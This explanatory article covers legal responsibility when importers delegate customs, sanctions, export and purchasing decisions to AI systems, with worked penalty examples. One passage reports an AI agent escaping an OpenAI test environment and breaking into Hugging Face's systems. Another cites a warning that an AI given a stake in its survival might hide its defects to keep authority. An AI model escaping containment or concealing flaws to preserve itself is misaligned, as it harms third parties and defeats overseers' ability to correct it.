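# Delegating trade and logistics decisions to AI while people stay responsible

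## What it means to delegate a decision and keep responsibility for it

Companies that move goods across borders make many small decisions every day: which tariff code a product falls under, whether a buyer is on a sanctions list, how much stock to reorder, which carrier gets the container. AI systems now prepare many of these decisions and make some of them without human involvement. Delegating a decision means giving someone or something else the authority to make it. People have delegated to clerks and brokers for centuries, on the understanding that whoever delegates still answers for the outcome. This is also true of people who delegate to software, but they lack several things that made delegation between people work.

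An invented US importer files 10,000 customs entry lines a month, each covering one kind of goods in a shipment, with its tariff code, value and origin. An AI system does the tariff classification, assigning each product the code that determines its duty rate and import rules. The importer's other software reorders stock when it runs low, books freight, and screens suppliers and buyers against sanctions lists. The classification system gives a $50,000 consignment of pump parts a code with a 2% duty rate, but the correct code carries 6%. The importer's customs broker, a firm licensed to conduct customs business for others, files the entry, and the importer pays $1,000 in duty instead of $3,000.

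This error shows the differences between authority, responsibility, accountability and liability, which people confuse in everyday speech. *Authority* is permission to take a decision on behalf of a person or organisation. The importer's head of customs gave the system authority, but none of the other three, when she let its codes go straight into entries. *Responsibility* is the duty to make sure that whoever or whatever takes the decision does so properly. It stayed with her and with the company that had put her in charge. *Accountability* means having to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, and bearing the consequences. Customs can ask the company how it arrived at the code, and the company's directors can ask her. *Liability* is the legal obligation to pay, repair or suffer a penalty. It falls on the importer of record, the party answerable to US customs for the entry, which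 owes the missing $2,000 and possibly a penalty.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes verifiable digital identities for AI agents, with software that records authority and responsibility separately. An ownership record ties an agent to the human responsible for it, and a delegation record lets the agent act for a limited time. In the paper's example, Alice permits her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses after the second time, but Alice is still the agent's owner.

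Writers use "responsibility" and "accountability" differently, which matters to anyone reading a contract or a company policy. In *Leaders can delegate responsibility, but not accountability*, Moriarty lets a manager hand over responsibility but not accountability, by which he means roughly what older management writers called responsibility. In Leading Blog (2011), leaders "assign" responsibility but never delegate it. These differences are mostly in wording. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), differs in substance because it defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. The recipient may be an AI system, and it is hard to see what a program would do with accountability.

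### Where the principle comes from

Henri Fayol, a mining executive and engineer, listed authority second among the fourteen principles of management in his 1916 book. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning summarises his point as a warning to managers that responsibility comes with authority. The principle leaves open who is responsible once a manager delegates that authority. James D. Mooney, an automobile executive, gave the answer that later writers repeat. In a passage collected in Quotewise's *James D. Mooney*, he writes that delegation creates a "dual responsibility", in which the subordinate owes the superior the work and the superior still has to answer for whether it gets done. The Leader Maker's *You Can't Delegate Responsibility* (2015) calls the same idea a very old saying in the US military.

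Courts have held supervisors to the principle that responsibility, unlike authority, cannot be delegated. NYPPL's *Responsibility, in contrast to authority, may not be delegated* (2011), from a blog on New York public employment law, describes *Dougherty v. Hennessy*, a disciplinary case in which a supervisor repeatedly argued that he had delegated the work to his assistant or someone else. The Appellate Division gave this argument little weight.

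Keeping responsibility for a delegated decision takes more than accepting blame afterwards. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) describes the 1995 collapse of Barings Bank, where Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the back office that recorded it, and nobody clearly supervised him. The inquiry faulted managers for failing to understand the activity they had delegated, separate duties, set up controls and act on warnings, but it did not fault delegation itself. Each failure has a direct counterpart at an importer whose classification system also writes the only record of why it chose a code.

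Common law has a related rule in the law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. What the agent does within its authority binds the principal, so if a purchasing clerk signs an order she was authorized to sign, her employer owes the price. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt cites, points out that a principal is not liable for acts outside both the agent's actual authority (what the principal granted) and its apparent authority (what the principal's conduct led outsiders to believe).

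Computing has its own version, a well-known slide said to come from a 1979 IBM training course. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said it came from internal training in 1979. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding the slide, but this is weak evidence against its authenticity, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. A post on the forum Metabunk quotes a January 2025 article on IBM's own site that credits the line to a 1979 training manual, but the company may have repeated an attribution already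 in circulation. The attribution to IBM in 1979 is plausible but rests on one person's word.

If a computer cannot be accountable, someone else has to be, but it does not follow that the computer must not make the decision. A commenter on Metabunk makes a similar objection, that whoever delegated authority to the tool is accountable. Taken literally, the slide's rule would forbid even a simple program that reorders stock when it falls to a fixed level.

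### Why software is not an agent in law

On the prevailing view, agency law does not govern the relation between a company and its software, even when the software is called an "AI agent". Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement, published in 2006, which says that a program cannot act as principal or agent and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This is because agency, by definition, requires consent from both sides, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that agency law relies on penalties to discipline agents, and calls it a mistake to equate computer agents with human ones.

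Whether agency law should apply to software is not quite settled. The Restatement's comment contains the words "at present", and Kolt lists scholars on both sides. Those who would extend agency law to software observe that it has always dealt with agents who use discretion and sometimes act against instructions. One compromise treats agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine to more autonomous systems. Chesterman's objection seems stronger. He argues that agency law would help least where people want it most, because the principal would not be liable when a system exceeded its authority, and the injured party would be left with a claim against a program. Treating the software as an instrument prevents the principal from avoiding liability in this way.

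English lawyers have reached much the same conclusion. The Ministry of Justice supports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce's July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on persons. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version has more than the draft on non-delegable duties of care, which leave their holder liable even after handing the work to a competent contractor. The statement does not bind courts, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that judges have so far decided little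 on the subject.

### What changes when the delegate is software

In Mooney's dual responsibility, the subordinate's part is to answer to the superior, which software cannot do. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) contrasts software with a human operator, who knows before acting that they may lose a job or a professional reputation over a bad decision. A program has no career to protect, prison cannot deter it, and unlike a contractor it owns nothing a court could take. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off after a bad decision, but the program had no stake in avoiding that when it acted.

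One objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable either, and we hold its makers and operators responsible instead. DeBardeleben grants that this is partly right, but answers that an organisation's liability affects the program's choices only through what the organisation builds beforehand, such as narrow permissions and a check by something other than the process that proposed the action. He also considers giving AI systems a stake in their own survival, and warns that such a system might conceal its defects to keep its authority. He offers no measurements, and concedes that the pressure on people is often weak. Still, he identifies what the importer has lost, which is a clerk with a personal reason to ask someone when unsure about the pump parts. Customs still bills the importer, whether or not one accepts the argument that nobody may be responsible for what a learning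 system does.

People also balk at instructions that make no sense. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without reflection. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety filters and system instructions set this zone in current AI systems, which carry out any order that these do not block. When agents delegate work in a chain, a small misunderstanding can pass from the first agent to the last. Spinellis adds that the vendor can change the model's behaviour without telling anyone, a hazard that employees do not pose.

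AI agents can also act too quickly and too often for a person to check each step. In July 2026 an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and that no human had directed the individual steps. At one action a minute, a person would have needed more than seven working weeks to check them all.

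Software errors also come in clusters. Suppose that the importer's 10,000 lines fall into 100 product families of 100 lines each, and that the system gets 2% of lines wrong on average. If each line went wrong independently, roughly as unrelated slips by many clerks do, the importer could expect 200 wrong lines a month with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and nearly every month would have between 160 and 240. But if the system reads the same product description the same way every time, each misreading makes all 100 lines in a family wrong. The average is still 200, but the standard deviation rises to 140. The importer then has a 13% chance of no wrong lines in a month and a 5% chance of 500 or more, and a family that is wrong in March will probably be wrong again in April. People make clustered errors too, for instance when a whole team follows the same faulty guidance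 sheet, and in both cases one correction fixes the whole cluster.

### Scores, drafts and actions

Conventional automation follows fixed rules. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts its predictable output with the probabilistic, context-dependent output of AI systems. Someone can check the rule "order 500 when stock falls below 200" once and know what it will do next year. Someone checking an AI system has to check its outputs as well.

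A *scoring model* produces a number, such as 0.87 for the likelihood that a buyer is the person named on a sanctions list. If the importer releases every shipment that scores below 0.80, whoever chose that threshold has decided thousands of cases in advance. The importer has then delegated the individual decisions, even though the model only produces scores.

A *language model that drafts* produces text, such as a proposed tariff code with reasons or an email to a carrier. Nothing happens until a person or another program uses the text. An *AI agent* takes the action itself. Kolt describes an agent as usually a language model with the means to plan, store information and operate other software. An agent told to keep the warehouse full through December at low cost might check stock, compare freight rates and book shipments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that vague instructions like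 this leave the agent more discretion over how to carry out the task. In this example, nobody told the agent whether air freight was acceptable, so in effect it decides that too.

The same language model can be used in a drafting tool or in an agent. The difference is the access that the deployer, the organisation using the system, has given it. A company can turn a drafting tool into an agent by adding one set of login details.

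### Four forms of human involvement

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, reports that recent research treats decision authority as a continuum between people and AI systems. Four points on this continuum cover most arrangements in trade and logistics.

| Form | What the person does | When the decision takes effect | At the example importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, with the system's suggestion to hand | When the person acts | A specialist classifies a new product after reading a draft code |
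| Approval (human in the loop) | Accepts or rejects each proposed action | After the person approves | An analyst clears each possible sanctions match before goods ship |
| Supervision (human on the loop) | Watches and can intervene | At once, unless the person steps in | A planner follows automated orders and freight bookings and can cancel them |
| Rules and audit | Sets limits beforehand and checks afterwards | At once | Codes for repeat products go straight into entries, and a specialist audits a sample |

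A company may not have the arrangement it says it has. If the importer asked one full-time employee with 160 working hours a month to approve all 10,000 lines, she would have just under a minute for each. She might well approve them without checking, which would leave the company with a rules-and-audit arrangement that lacks the audit. Supervision also depends on having time to step in. A planner can stop a freight booking that the carrier lets customers cancel until evening, but can hardly stop an entry that software files within seconds.

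Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research for the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too high an error rate. They give no figure and say it depends on the goal and the field. They also distinguish continuous monitoring from periodic and event-triggered monitoring. With an event trigger, a company can have the system file routine lines by itself and escalate unusual ones to a person within the same workflow.

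The further a company moves down the table, the more it depends on work done before and after the decision. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a conceptual paper by Mateescu from September 2026, sets five conditions for delegation to stay legitimate. The user must have authorised it and be able to revoke it, its scope must have limits, the user must be able to reconstruct what the system did and why, the user must be able to interrupt or refuse, and people must keep the practical skill to judge the work. The last condition is the easiest to neglect because nothing goes visibly wrong when it lapses. An importer whose specialists have not classified a product by hand for three years can still draw an audit sample every month, but it may have nobody left who can tell that the pump parts are misclassified.

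## Who answers in law for customs entries, sanctions checks and exports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that collects duties, holds the importer of record responsible for the tariff code, value and origin on a customs entry, whether a clerk or an AI system chose the code. Anyone trying to find out who is responsible can therefore start with two documents rather than the software. The entry summary, CBP Form 7501, identifies the importer of record. The power of attorney, which authorises a customs broker to act for an importer, shows on whose behalf the broker filed.

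By statute, the importer of record can be the owner or purchaser of the goods, or a licensed broker designated by the owner, purchaser or consignee (the party receiving the goods). If a broker only files the entry, the importer is still legally responsible for it. A broker that agrees to appear as importer of record itself owes the duty. In the pump parts case, the broker filed as an agent, so the company owes the missing $2,000.

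### Reasonable care and the penalty ceilings

19 USC 1484 requires the importer of record to use "reasonable care" when making an entry, either in person or through an agent authorised in writing (govinfo, *Entry of merchandise*). The importer must also make a declaration under oath, which software cannot do (govinfo, *Declaration*). Congress added the reasonable care standard in the Customs Modernization Act of 1993, but Mondaq notes that no customs statute or regulation defines it unequivocally.

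Failure to use reasonable care is negligence, the lowest of three levels of fault in the penalty statute, 19 USC 1592. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Customs penalties for fraud, negligence, and gross negligence* describes gross negligence as actual knowledge or wanton disregard, and fraud as a voluntary and intentional violation. The firm says CBP treats most first-time classification errors as negligence unless it finds evidence of greater awareness. An importer that knows its system misclassifies pump parts and keeps using it therefore risks a finding of gross negligence.

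Suppose that an importer declares goods with a dutiable value of $100,000 at a 4% rate when the correct rate is 10%. It pays $4,000 instead of $10,000, a shortfall of $6,000. Suppose also that the goods have a domestic value, roughly their selling price in the United States, of $130,000. The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, then sets these ceilings:

| Level of fault | Ceiling if duty was lost | In the example | Ceiling if no duty was lost |
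|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the lost duty, or domestic value if lower | $12,000 | 20% of dutiable value |
| Gross negligence | Four times the lost duty, or domestic value if lower | $24,000 | 40% of dutiable value |
| Fraud | Domestic value | $130,000 | Domestic value |

The importer owes the missing $6,000 on top of any penalty. The maximum penalty can be higher for an error that costs the government nothing than for one that costs it money. If the wrong code had carried the same 10% rate as the right one, the maximum penalty for negligence would have been $20,000.

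Liability grows quickly when software repeats an error. Misclassifying one $50,000 consignment of pump parts loses $2,000 in duty and carries a maximum negligence penalty of $4,000. If the system gives the same wrong code to all 100 lines in the product family in a month, each worth $50,000, the lost duty is $200,000 and the maximum penalty is $400,000.

CBP often settles for less than the maximum penalty. An importer can petition for a reduction and, under the customs regulations in the eCFR, also argue its case orally. Executive Order 14411, which President Trump signed on 3 June 2026, directs the Department of Homeland Security to take steps towards making importers pay at least 50% of the assessed penalty, with an exception for national security, and to end reductions for repeat offenders (Federal Register, 2026). Under that minimum, an importer assessed a $12,000 penalty would pay at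 least $6,000. The order does not itself change what an importer owes, so a company facing a penalty has to check which mitigation standards CBP is applying.

CBP can penalise parties other than the importer of record, because section 1592 covers any "person" who enters or introduces goods by means of a material false statement. Great Lakes Customs Law's *19 USC 1592 Customs Penalties* warns that liability can extend to officers, employees and agents. In *United States v. Trek Leather* (2014), a federal appeals court held a company's president personally liable over undervalued men's suits, although he was not the importer of record. The court relied on his own role in bringing in the suits, so the example importer's head of customs would not be liable merely because of her job title.

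### Relying on a code from an AI system

In a negligence court case, the government has to prove only the false statement or omission. The importer must then show that it was not negligent, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. An importer that used a code chosen by an AI system therefore needs evidence of its own care, and proving that the system chose the code is not enough.

Courts have ruled on companies and importers that relied on people in similar ways. In *United States v. Golden Ship Trading* (2001), the Court of International Trade found that an importer had not used reasonable care because she accepted her exporter's word on where T-shirts came from without trying to verify it. In *United States v. Optrex America* (2008), the same court found a company negligent for continuing to use a tariff code that its own lawyers had questioned. Using an AI's tariff code without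 checking it resembles accepting the exporter's word, and failing to follow up on a low confidence score is similar to disregarding the lawyers' doubts.

The importer arguably deserves more credit than this. Under CBP's guidance, consulting a qualified expert counts in an importer's favour if the expert had the full facts. An importer that has measured a classification system's error rate on its own products may have better evidence of care than one that trusts an experienced clerk whose error rate nobody has measured. But that evidence would come from the testing, and a vendor's accuracy figure for other companies' goods would be much weaker.

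When an importer uses AI, the standard probably requires it at least to give the system a full and accurate description of each product, have someone competent check the product's code before it is used on repeat entries, and act on signs of error. At half an hour for each of the example importer's 100 product families, a specialist would need 50 hours to check every code once. That seems reasonable when one misclassified family could lead to $200,000 in lost duty in a month.

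Under section 1592, clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. An electronic system's unintended repetition of an initial clerical error does not make such a pattern, according to the wording quoted in PocketLaw's *Penalties for fraud, gross negligence, and negligence*. CBP's penalty guidelines describe a clerical error as a mistake in arithmetic or transcription. If an employee mistypes one digit in the product database and the software copies it into 100 lines, the importer has a good defence, at least until CBP points out the error. The most important case for AI classification is a model that reads an accurate description and picks the wrong code. The exception probably does not cover that case, because the mistake is not one of arithmetic or transcription.

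### What the broker answers for

Licensed customs brokers have their own duty under 19 CFR part 111 to exercise "responsible supervision and control" over the customs business they conduct. CBP considers factors such as the training and written instructions that employees receive, how often CBP rejects the broker's filings, and how often a licensed person supervises and audits the work. CBP wrote these factors with employees in mind, but a broker can apply most of them to software, for instance by tracking rejections separately for entries that an AI system prepared. A broker that passes 10,000 tariff codes a month from a client's system straight to CBP, without a licensed person checking a sample, would struggle to show that it supervised the work adequately.

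The broker statute, 19 USC 1641, caps money penalties at $30,000, although a broker can also lose its licence. CBP is revising its guidelines so that it can pursue brokers under section 1592 as well, according to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026), which republishes an update from the freight company Flexport. For the pump parts family, the section 1592 ceiling for negligence is $400,000 for one month, more than thirteen times the $30,000 cap.

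### Which functions need a broker's licence

An importer may conduct its own customs business without a licence. A company that does so for others needs one. This can include a software vendor that never files an entry, because the statutory definition of customs business covers preparing documents, or parts of them, in any format for filing with CBP. The Court of International Trade called this definition "very broad" in *Delgado v. United States* (2008), and CBP has cited that decision when applying the definition. In 2009, CBP ruled on whether a company could hire an unlicensed contractor to use optical character recognition, software that reads text from scanned documents.

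In ruling HQ H350722, issued on 16 January 2026, CBP applied the definition to a foreign online platform that had no broker's licence. *Even AI Needs a License* (Diaz, 2026) lists the platform's four services: connecting importers to brokers, extracting entry data from shipping documents, suggesting tariff codes, and submitting Form 5106, which registers a new importer.

CBP allowed a company to run a platform matching importers with brokers without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* explains that the company took no active part in deciding what information a broker needed for an entry, or in sending it to CBP. But the platform could not act as an intermediary when an importer and broker signed a power of attorney. CBP also had doubts about the platform's chat function, because brokers' confidential client information would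 be stored on an unlicensed company's servers. Importers may still share their own data there. Charging a fee that depended on the broker's entry might break another rule.

The platform's document extraction tool scanned shipping documents, picked out the data needed for entry, and could pre-fill an entry document. CBP held that this was customs business. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, explains that the company was selecting which shipment details mattered for entry, and that the law covers even partial preparation of a document that nobody files. This may surprise vendors, who tend to see extraction as just typing.

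*Tariff codes.* The first six digits of a code are the same in most countries, while the eighth digit sets the US duty rate and the last two are mainly for statistics. CBP did not object to an AI tool that suggests six-digit codes as general information, unconnected to an actual import. When the tool gives eight or ten digits to customers who have engaged a broker through the same platform, CBP considers the company to be directing how they prepare the entry. Finn adds that a tool may still be allowed if it offers only general guidance, operates independently of the broker services, and has a meaningful disclaimer. A disclaimer alone would probably not be enough if the tool's output goes into the broker's entry form.

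The platform had certified and submitted Form 5106 for several new importers. CBP held that only a licensed broker may do this on another party's behalf. According to Finn, CBP had never said so explicitly before.

The ruling is about licences. It does not decide who pays when an eight-digit code is wrong or prevent an importer from using an AI system on its own goods. The example importer can have its own employees run a classification system and send ten-digit codes to its broker. If it buys the codes as a service, it should find out whether the vendor holds a licence and, if not, whether the vendor is in effect preparing entries. CBP ruled on one platform's facts, so a vendor that sells the same kind of tool without a broker network has a better argument that it needs no licence, but no assurance that CBP would agree.

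### Who the importer is

Naming an importer of record achieves little if CBP cannot find the company or collect from it. According to Braumiller Group's *The Foreign IOR Rule* (2026), CBP audits found $1.16 billion in lost revenue from foreign importers between January 2020 and August 2026, and the agency recovered 3.1% of it, compared with 15.2% for US importers. In 2026 the government began checking importers' identities much more strictly.

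In a notice published on 19 August, CBP (2026) warned that it would void an importer's number if the importer's Form 5106 data was inaccurate or incomplete. Enforcement began on 18 September. The physical address, email address and phone number must be the importer's own, and the physical address cannot be that of a broker, freight forwarder or registered agent. Brokers must exercise due diligence and should not send CBP information they have not verified. An intentional false statement can lead to prosecution, and CBP says claims are also possible under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money lost through false statements.

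Mondaq's *CBP Can Now Void Importer Of Record Numbers* distinguishes voided numbers from inactive ones. An inactive number can't be used for entries but still works for some other purposes, such as bonds, while a voided number is invalid for everything. The notice does not define "inaccurate", and CBP voids the number before emailing the importer at the latest address on file, so careless automation is risky. A tool that fills in the form from an invoice might enter the freight forwarder's email address as the importer's. CBP could then void the number, and the importer would not receive the email explaining why.

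From 5 January 2027, every entry must also state whether the importer of record is US or foreign. According to Mayer Brown's *CBP Issues Interim Final Rule Restricting Foreign Importers Of Record* (2026), a company counts as a US importer only if it is organised and located in the United States and either has at least 51% US beneficial owners who control it or directly owns a significant amount of unencumbered US real estate. A foreign importer must pass validation under CTPAT, CBP's supply-chain security programme, or use a broker that has passed it. If the foreign party neither owns nor is buying the goods, that broker must become the importer of record and so answers for the entry.

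CBP has said that an importer's status can change from one year to the next. Software that ticks the same box on all 10,000 lines a month will repeat an out-of-date answer until someone corrects it. CBP may suspend the importer's immediate delivery privileges after a wrong answer. The executive order also calls for a "good standing" requirement, under which an importer with a poor compliance history could not import at all. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied! This Week in International Trade (October 19, 2026)* (2026) reports that the authorities increasingly use AI and data analytics to find discrepancies in import declarations, and gives this as another reason to disclose errors voluntarily before CBP finds them.

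### The declarant in the European Union

Under EU law, too, liability depends first on whose name is on the paperwork, but a broker can become liable for duty more readily than under US law. Under article 18 of the Union Customs Code, a *direct representative* acts in the client's name and on the client's behalf, so the client is the declarant. An *indirect representative* acts on the client's behalf but in its own name, so it is itself the declarant. The declarant owes the import duty under article 77, and the client of an indirect representative owes it too.

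If a Dutch company imported the pump parts through a direct representative and a wrong code left €2,000 of duty unpaid, customs would collect it from the company. If the representative were indirect, customs could demand the full €2,000 from either of them. Article 77 also extends the debt to anyone who supplied information for the declaration and knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that it was false. A firm that kept supplying codes from a system it knew to be faulty might fall under this rule.

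Article 15 makes whoever lodges a declaration responsible for its accuracy and completeness, and binds a representative who lodges it as well. The article has no equivalent of reasonable care. Care may still matter when a national authority decides on a penalty, because member states set their own penalties for customs offences.

A representative must also state that it is acting as one. If it does not, or if it has no authority from the client, it counts as acting for itself under article 19. A broker whose filing software leaves out this statement may therefore owe duty on a client's goods.

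### Sanctions breaches without fault

Under sanctions law, whoever carries out a prohibited transaction answers for it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces most sanctions, can impose a civil penalty on a company even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that its customer was under sanctions, a standard lawyers call strict liability. Criminal prosecution requires a wilful violation.

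Suppose the example importer also exports, and its screening model gives a buyer a score of 0.78 for similarity to a name on the sanctions list. The company releases every order that scores below 0.80, and the buyer turns out to be the person on the list. The company has breached the sanctions, even if the threshold was sensible. Perfect name matching would not remove the risk either, because OFAC also blocks companies in which sanctioned persons together own 50% or more, even if those companies are not on any list.

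The quality of the company's controls affects the penalty. Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC separates egregious cases from the rest, giving particular weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and what its managers knew. The company's compliance programme is also a relevant factor. For a $60,000 sale that violated the main sanctions statute and that the company did not voluntarily report, the starting penalty at 2025 amounts was $100,000 in an ordinary case and $377,700 in an egregious one, before OFAC adjusted it for the other factors.

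OFAC's 2019 framework for compliance programmes has five parts: senior management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. It also lists faulty screening software as a recurring cause of breaches. Apple paid $466,912 in 2019 to settle a case in which its screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. Apple had no test that would have exposed this failure.

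Logistics companies can be liable for sanctions violations, just as buyers and sellers can. Mondaq's *What Happened This Month In International Trade (September 2025)* (2025) reports that a Houston freight forwarder agreed to pay OFAC $1.6 million in a settlement. A forwarder that relies on its customer's screening may never have seen how that screening works, but under strict liability it is still answerable if the screening fails.

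### Who answers for an export licence decision

The exporter has to determine whether the goods, destination, end user and end use require an export licence. If they do, a government agency decides whether to grant it. For most US goods with both civilian and military uses, that agency is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

Under the bureau's regulations, the exporter is normally the US principal party in interest, usually the US seller. But if the foreign buyer arranges the export through its own US agent, the buyer can take on the licensing duties in writing, which makes its agent the exporter. The regulations let the parties delegate tasks as they wish, but delegating authority does not in itself relieve anyone of responsibility for compliance.

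Companies can confuse responsibility for an export licence with responsibility for the export filing. Jones Walker's *Warehouses, Brokers, And FTZs* (2025) explains that since 15 September 2025, when goods that entered the United States are later exported from a warehouse, the warehouse operator may count as the US principal party in interest for the filing. This rule determines who must supply the export data, but the company still has to work out separately who is responsible for the licence.

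Some industrial pumps need a licence for certain destinations because their corrosion-resistant materials make them useful in chemical weapons production. If an AI tool reads "steel pump", misses the alloy lining and marks the product as uncontrolled, the exporter breaks the rules by shipping it without a licence, and here too civil penalties do not require knowledge. A licence would not help if the tool had put the same description in the application, because a licence covers only the goods, parties and end use the exporter described.

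## Who is bound by an AI agent's orders and bookings, and who bears the loss

Customs, sanctions and export law determine what a company owes the state, while its obligations to suppliers and carriers depend mostly on contract law. Suppose the example importer needs 60 cartons of pump seals at $50 each, a $3,000 order. The supplier, an American wholesaler, sells them by the carton or by the pallet of 40 cartons. The importer's AI purchasing agent mistakes cartons for pallets and orders 60 pallets through the supplier's ordering system. The order comes to 2,400 cartons for $120,000, and the importer has no use for 2,340 of them. The supplier's software accepts the order within a second, and nobody at either company looks at it until the next morning.

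### Whether there is a contract

An AI agent's order or booking can almost certainly form a contract under US law, even if no person reviewed it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. The act calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent", but this does not make it an agent under agency law. Under the Massachusetts version, published in the Legislature's *Section 14*, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

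The importer is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the order was the software's act and not its own. Section 9 of the uniform act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, a person's acts include what their electronic agent does as their tool.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, addresses attribution more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, which here is the importer, not the vendor that built the agent. An unexpected outcome is not enough to escape attribution. The law also covers "non-deterministic" systems, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, as often happens with language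 models.

A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and no country appears to have enacted this one. A status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September has no column for it, and UNCITRAL's list of model laws enacted in 2025 includes only those on electronic transferable records, cross-border insolvency and electronic commerce. UNCITRAL's secretariat is now working on a single text that would combine the 2024 rules with its older electronic commerce laws, which countries have adopted unevenly (UNCITRAL, 2026). The Commonwealth published its own model law on digital trade in 2025, partly to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*). For now, article 7 is mainly useful as a guide to how lawyers from many countries think courts should treat these cases.

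Internal limits on the agent probably do not help the importer either. If the importer told its agent to spend no more than $10,000 but did not tell the supplier, the supplier saw only an order from a customer's usual account. The same goes for freight. The agent books three large trailers because sixty single-stacked pallets will not fit in two, when the importer needed only two pallet spaces. The haulier does not know how many pump seals the importer needs, and can charge whatever its terms allow for a late cancellation.

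### Whether the importer can undo the order

The uniform act has a section on errors, but it was written for a different kind of mistake.

It mainly protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the error. The importer's agent is not an individual, so this rule does not apply.

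Another rule, in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, applies when parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid an erroneous record that the other would have caught by following it too. The importer and supplier could agree, for example, that the supplier's system will restate any order above $10,000 in single cartons and wait for a person to confirm it. But the rule covers errors that occur "in a transmission between parties", and the supplier could object that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it. A plain clause letting the importer cancel any order that a person has not confirmed would be safer. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) may lead to standard terms for businesses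 that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

Without such a clause, the importer has to rely on the general law of mistake. The best-known judgment on mistakes in contracts made between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software designed mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for the software to use when the exchange had few or no orders. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, and the exchange was left with very few orders. Quoine's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically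 bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that a contract existed as soon as one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although nobody knew beforehand that there would be a trade or at what price. To undo it for mistake at common law, Quoine had to show that the customers were mistaken about a term of the contract and that B2C2 knew this. The majority found that the customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. Because software has no knowledge, the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the program and the time the contract was made. He had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 and had not planned to exploit anyone's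 mistake. The trades stood, and Quoine breached its contract by cancelling them, because its own terms made filled orders irreversible. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of such trades would at once have recognised a fundamental mistake.

The importer has a better argument than Quoine's customers had, because it was mistaken about the quantity, which is a term of the contract. But to undo the order it must show that the supplier knew of the mistake, and the supplier's automation makes that harder. A clerk who saw a regular buyer of 60 cartons order 2,400 would probably have called to check. The supplier's software checks only stock and credit, and its programmers probably never thought about pallets, so under the majority's test nobody at the supplier knew of the mistake.

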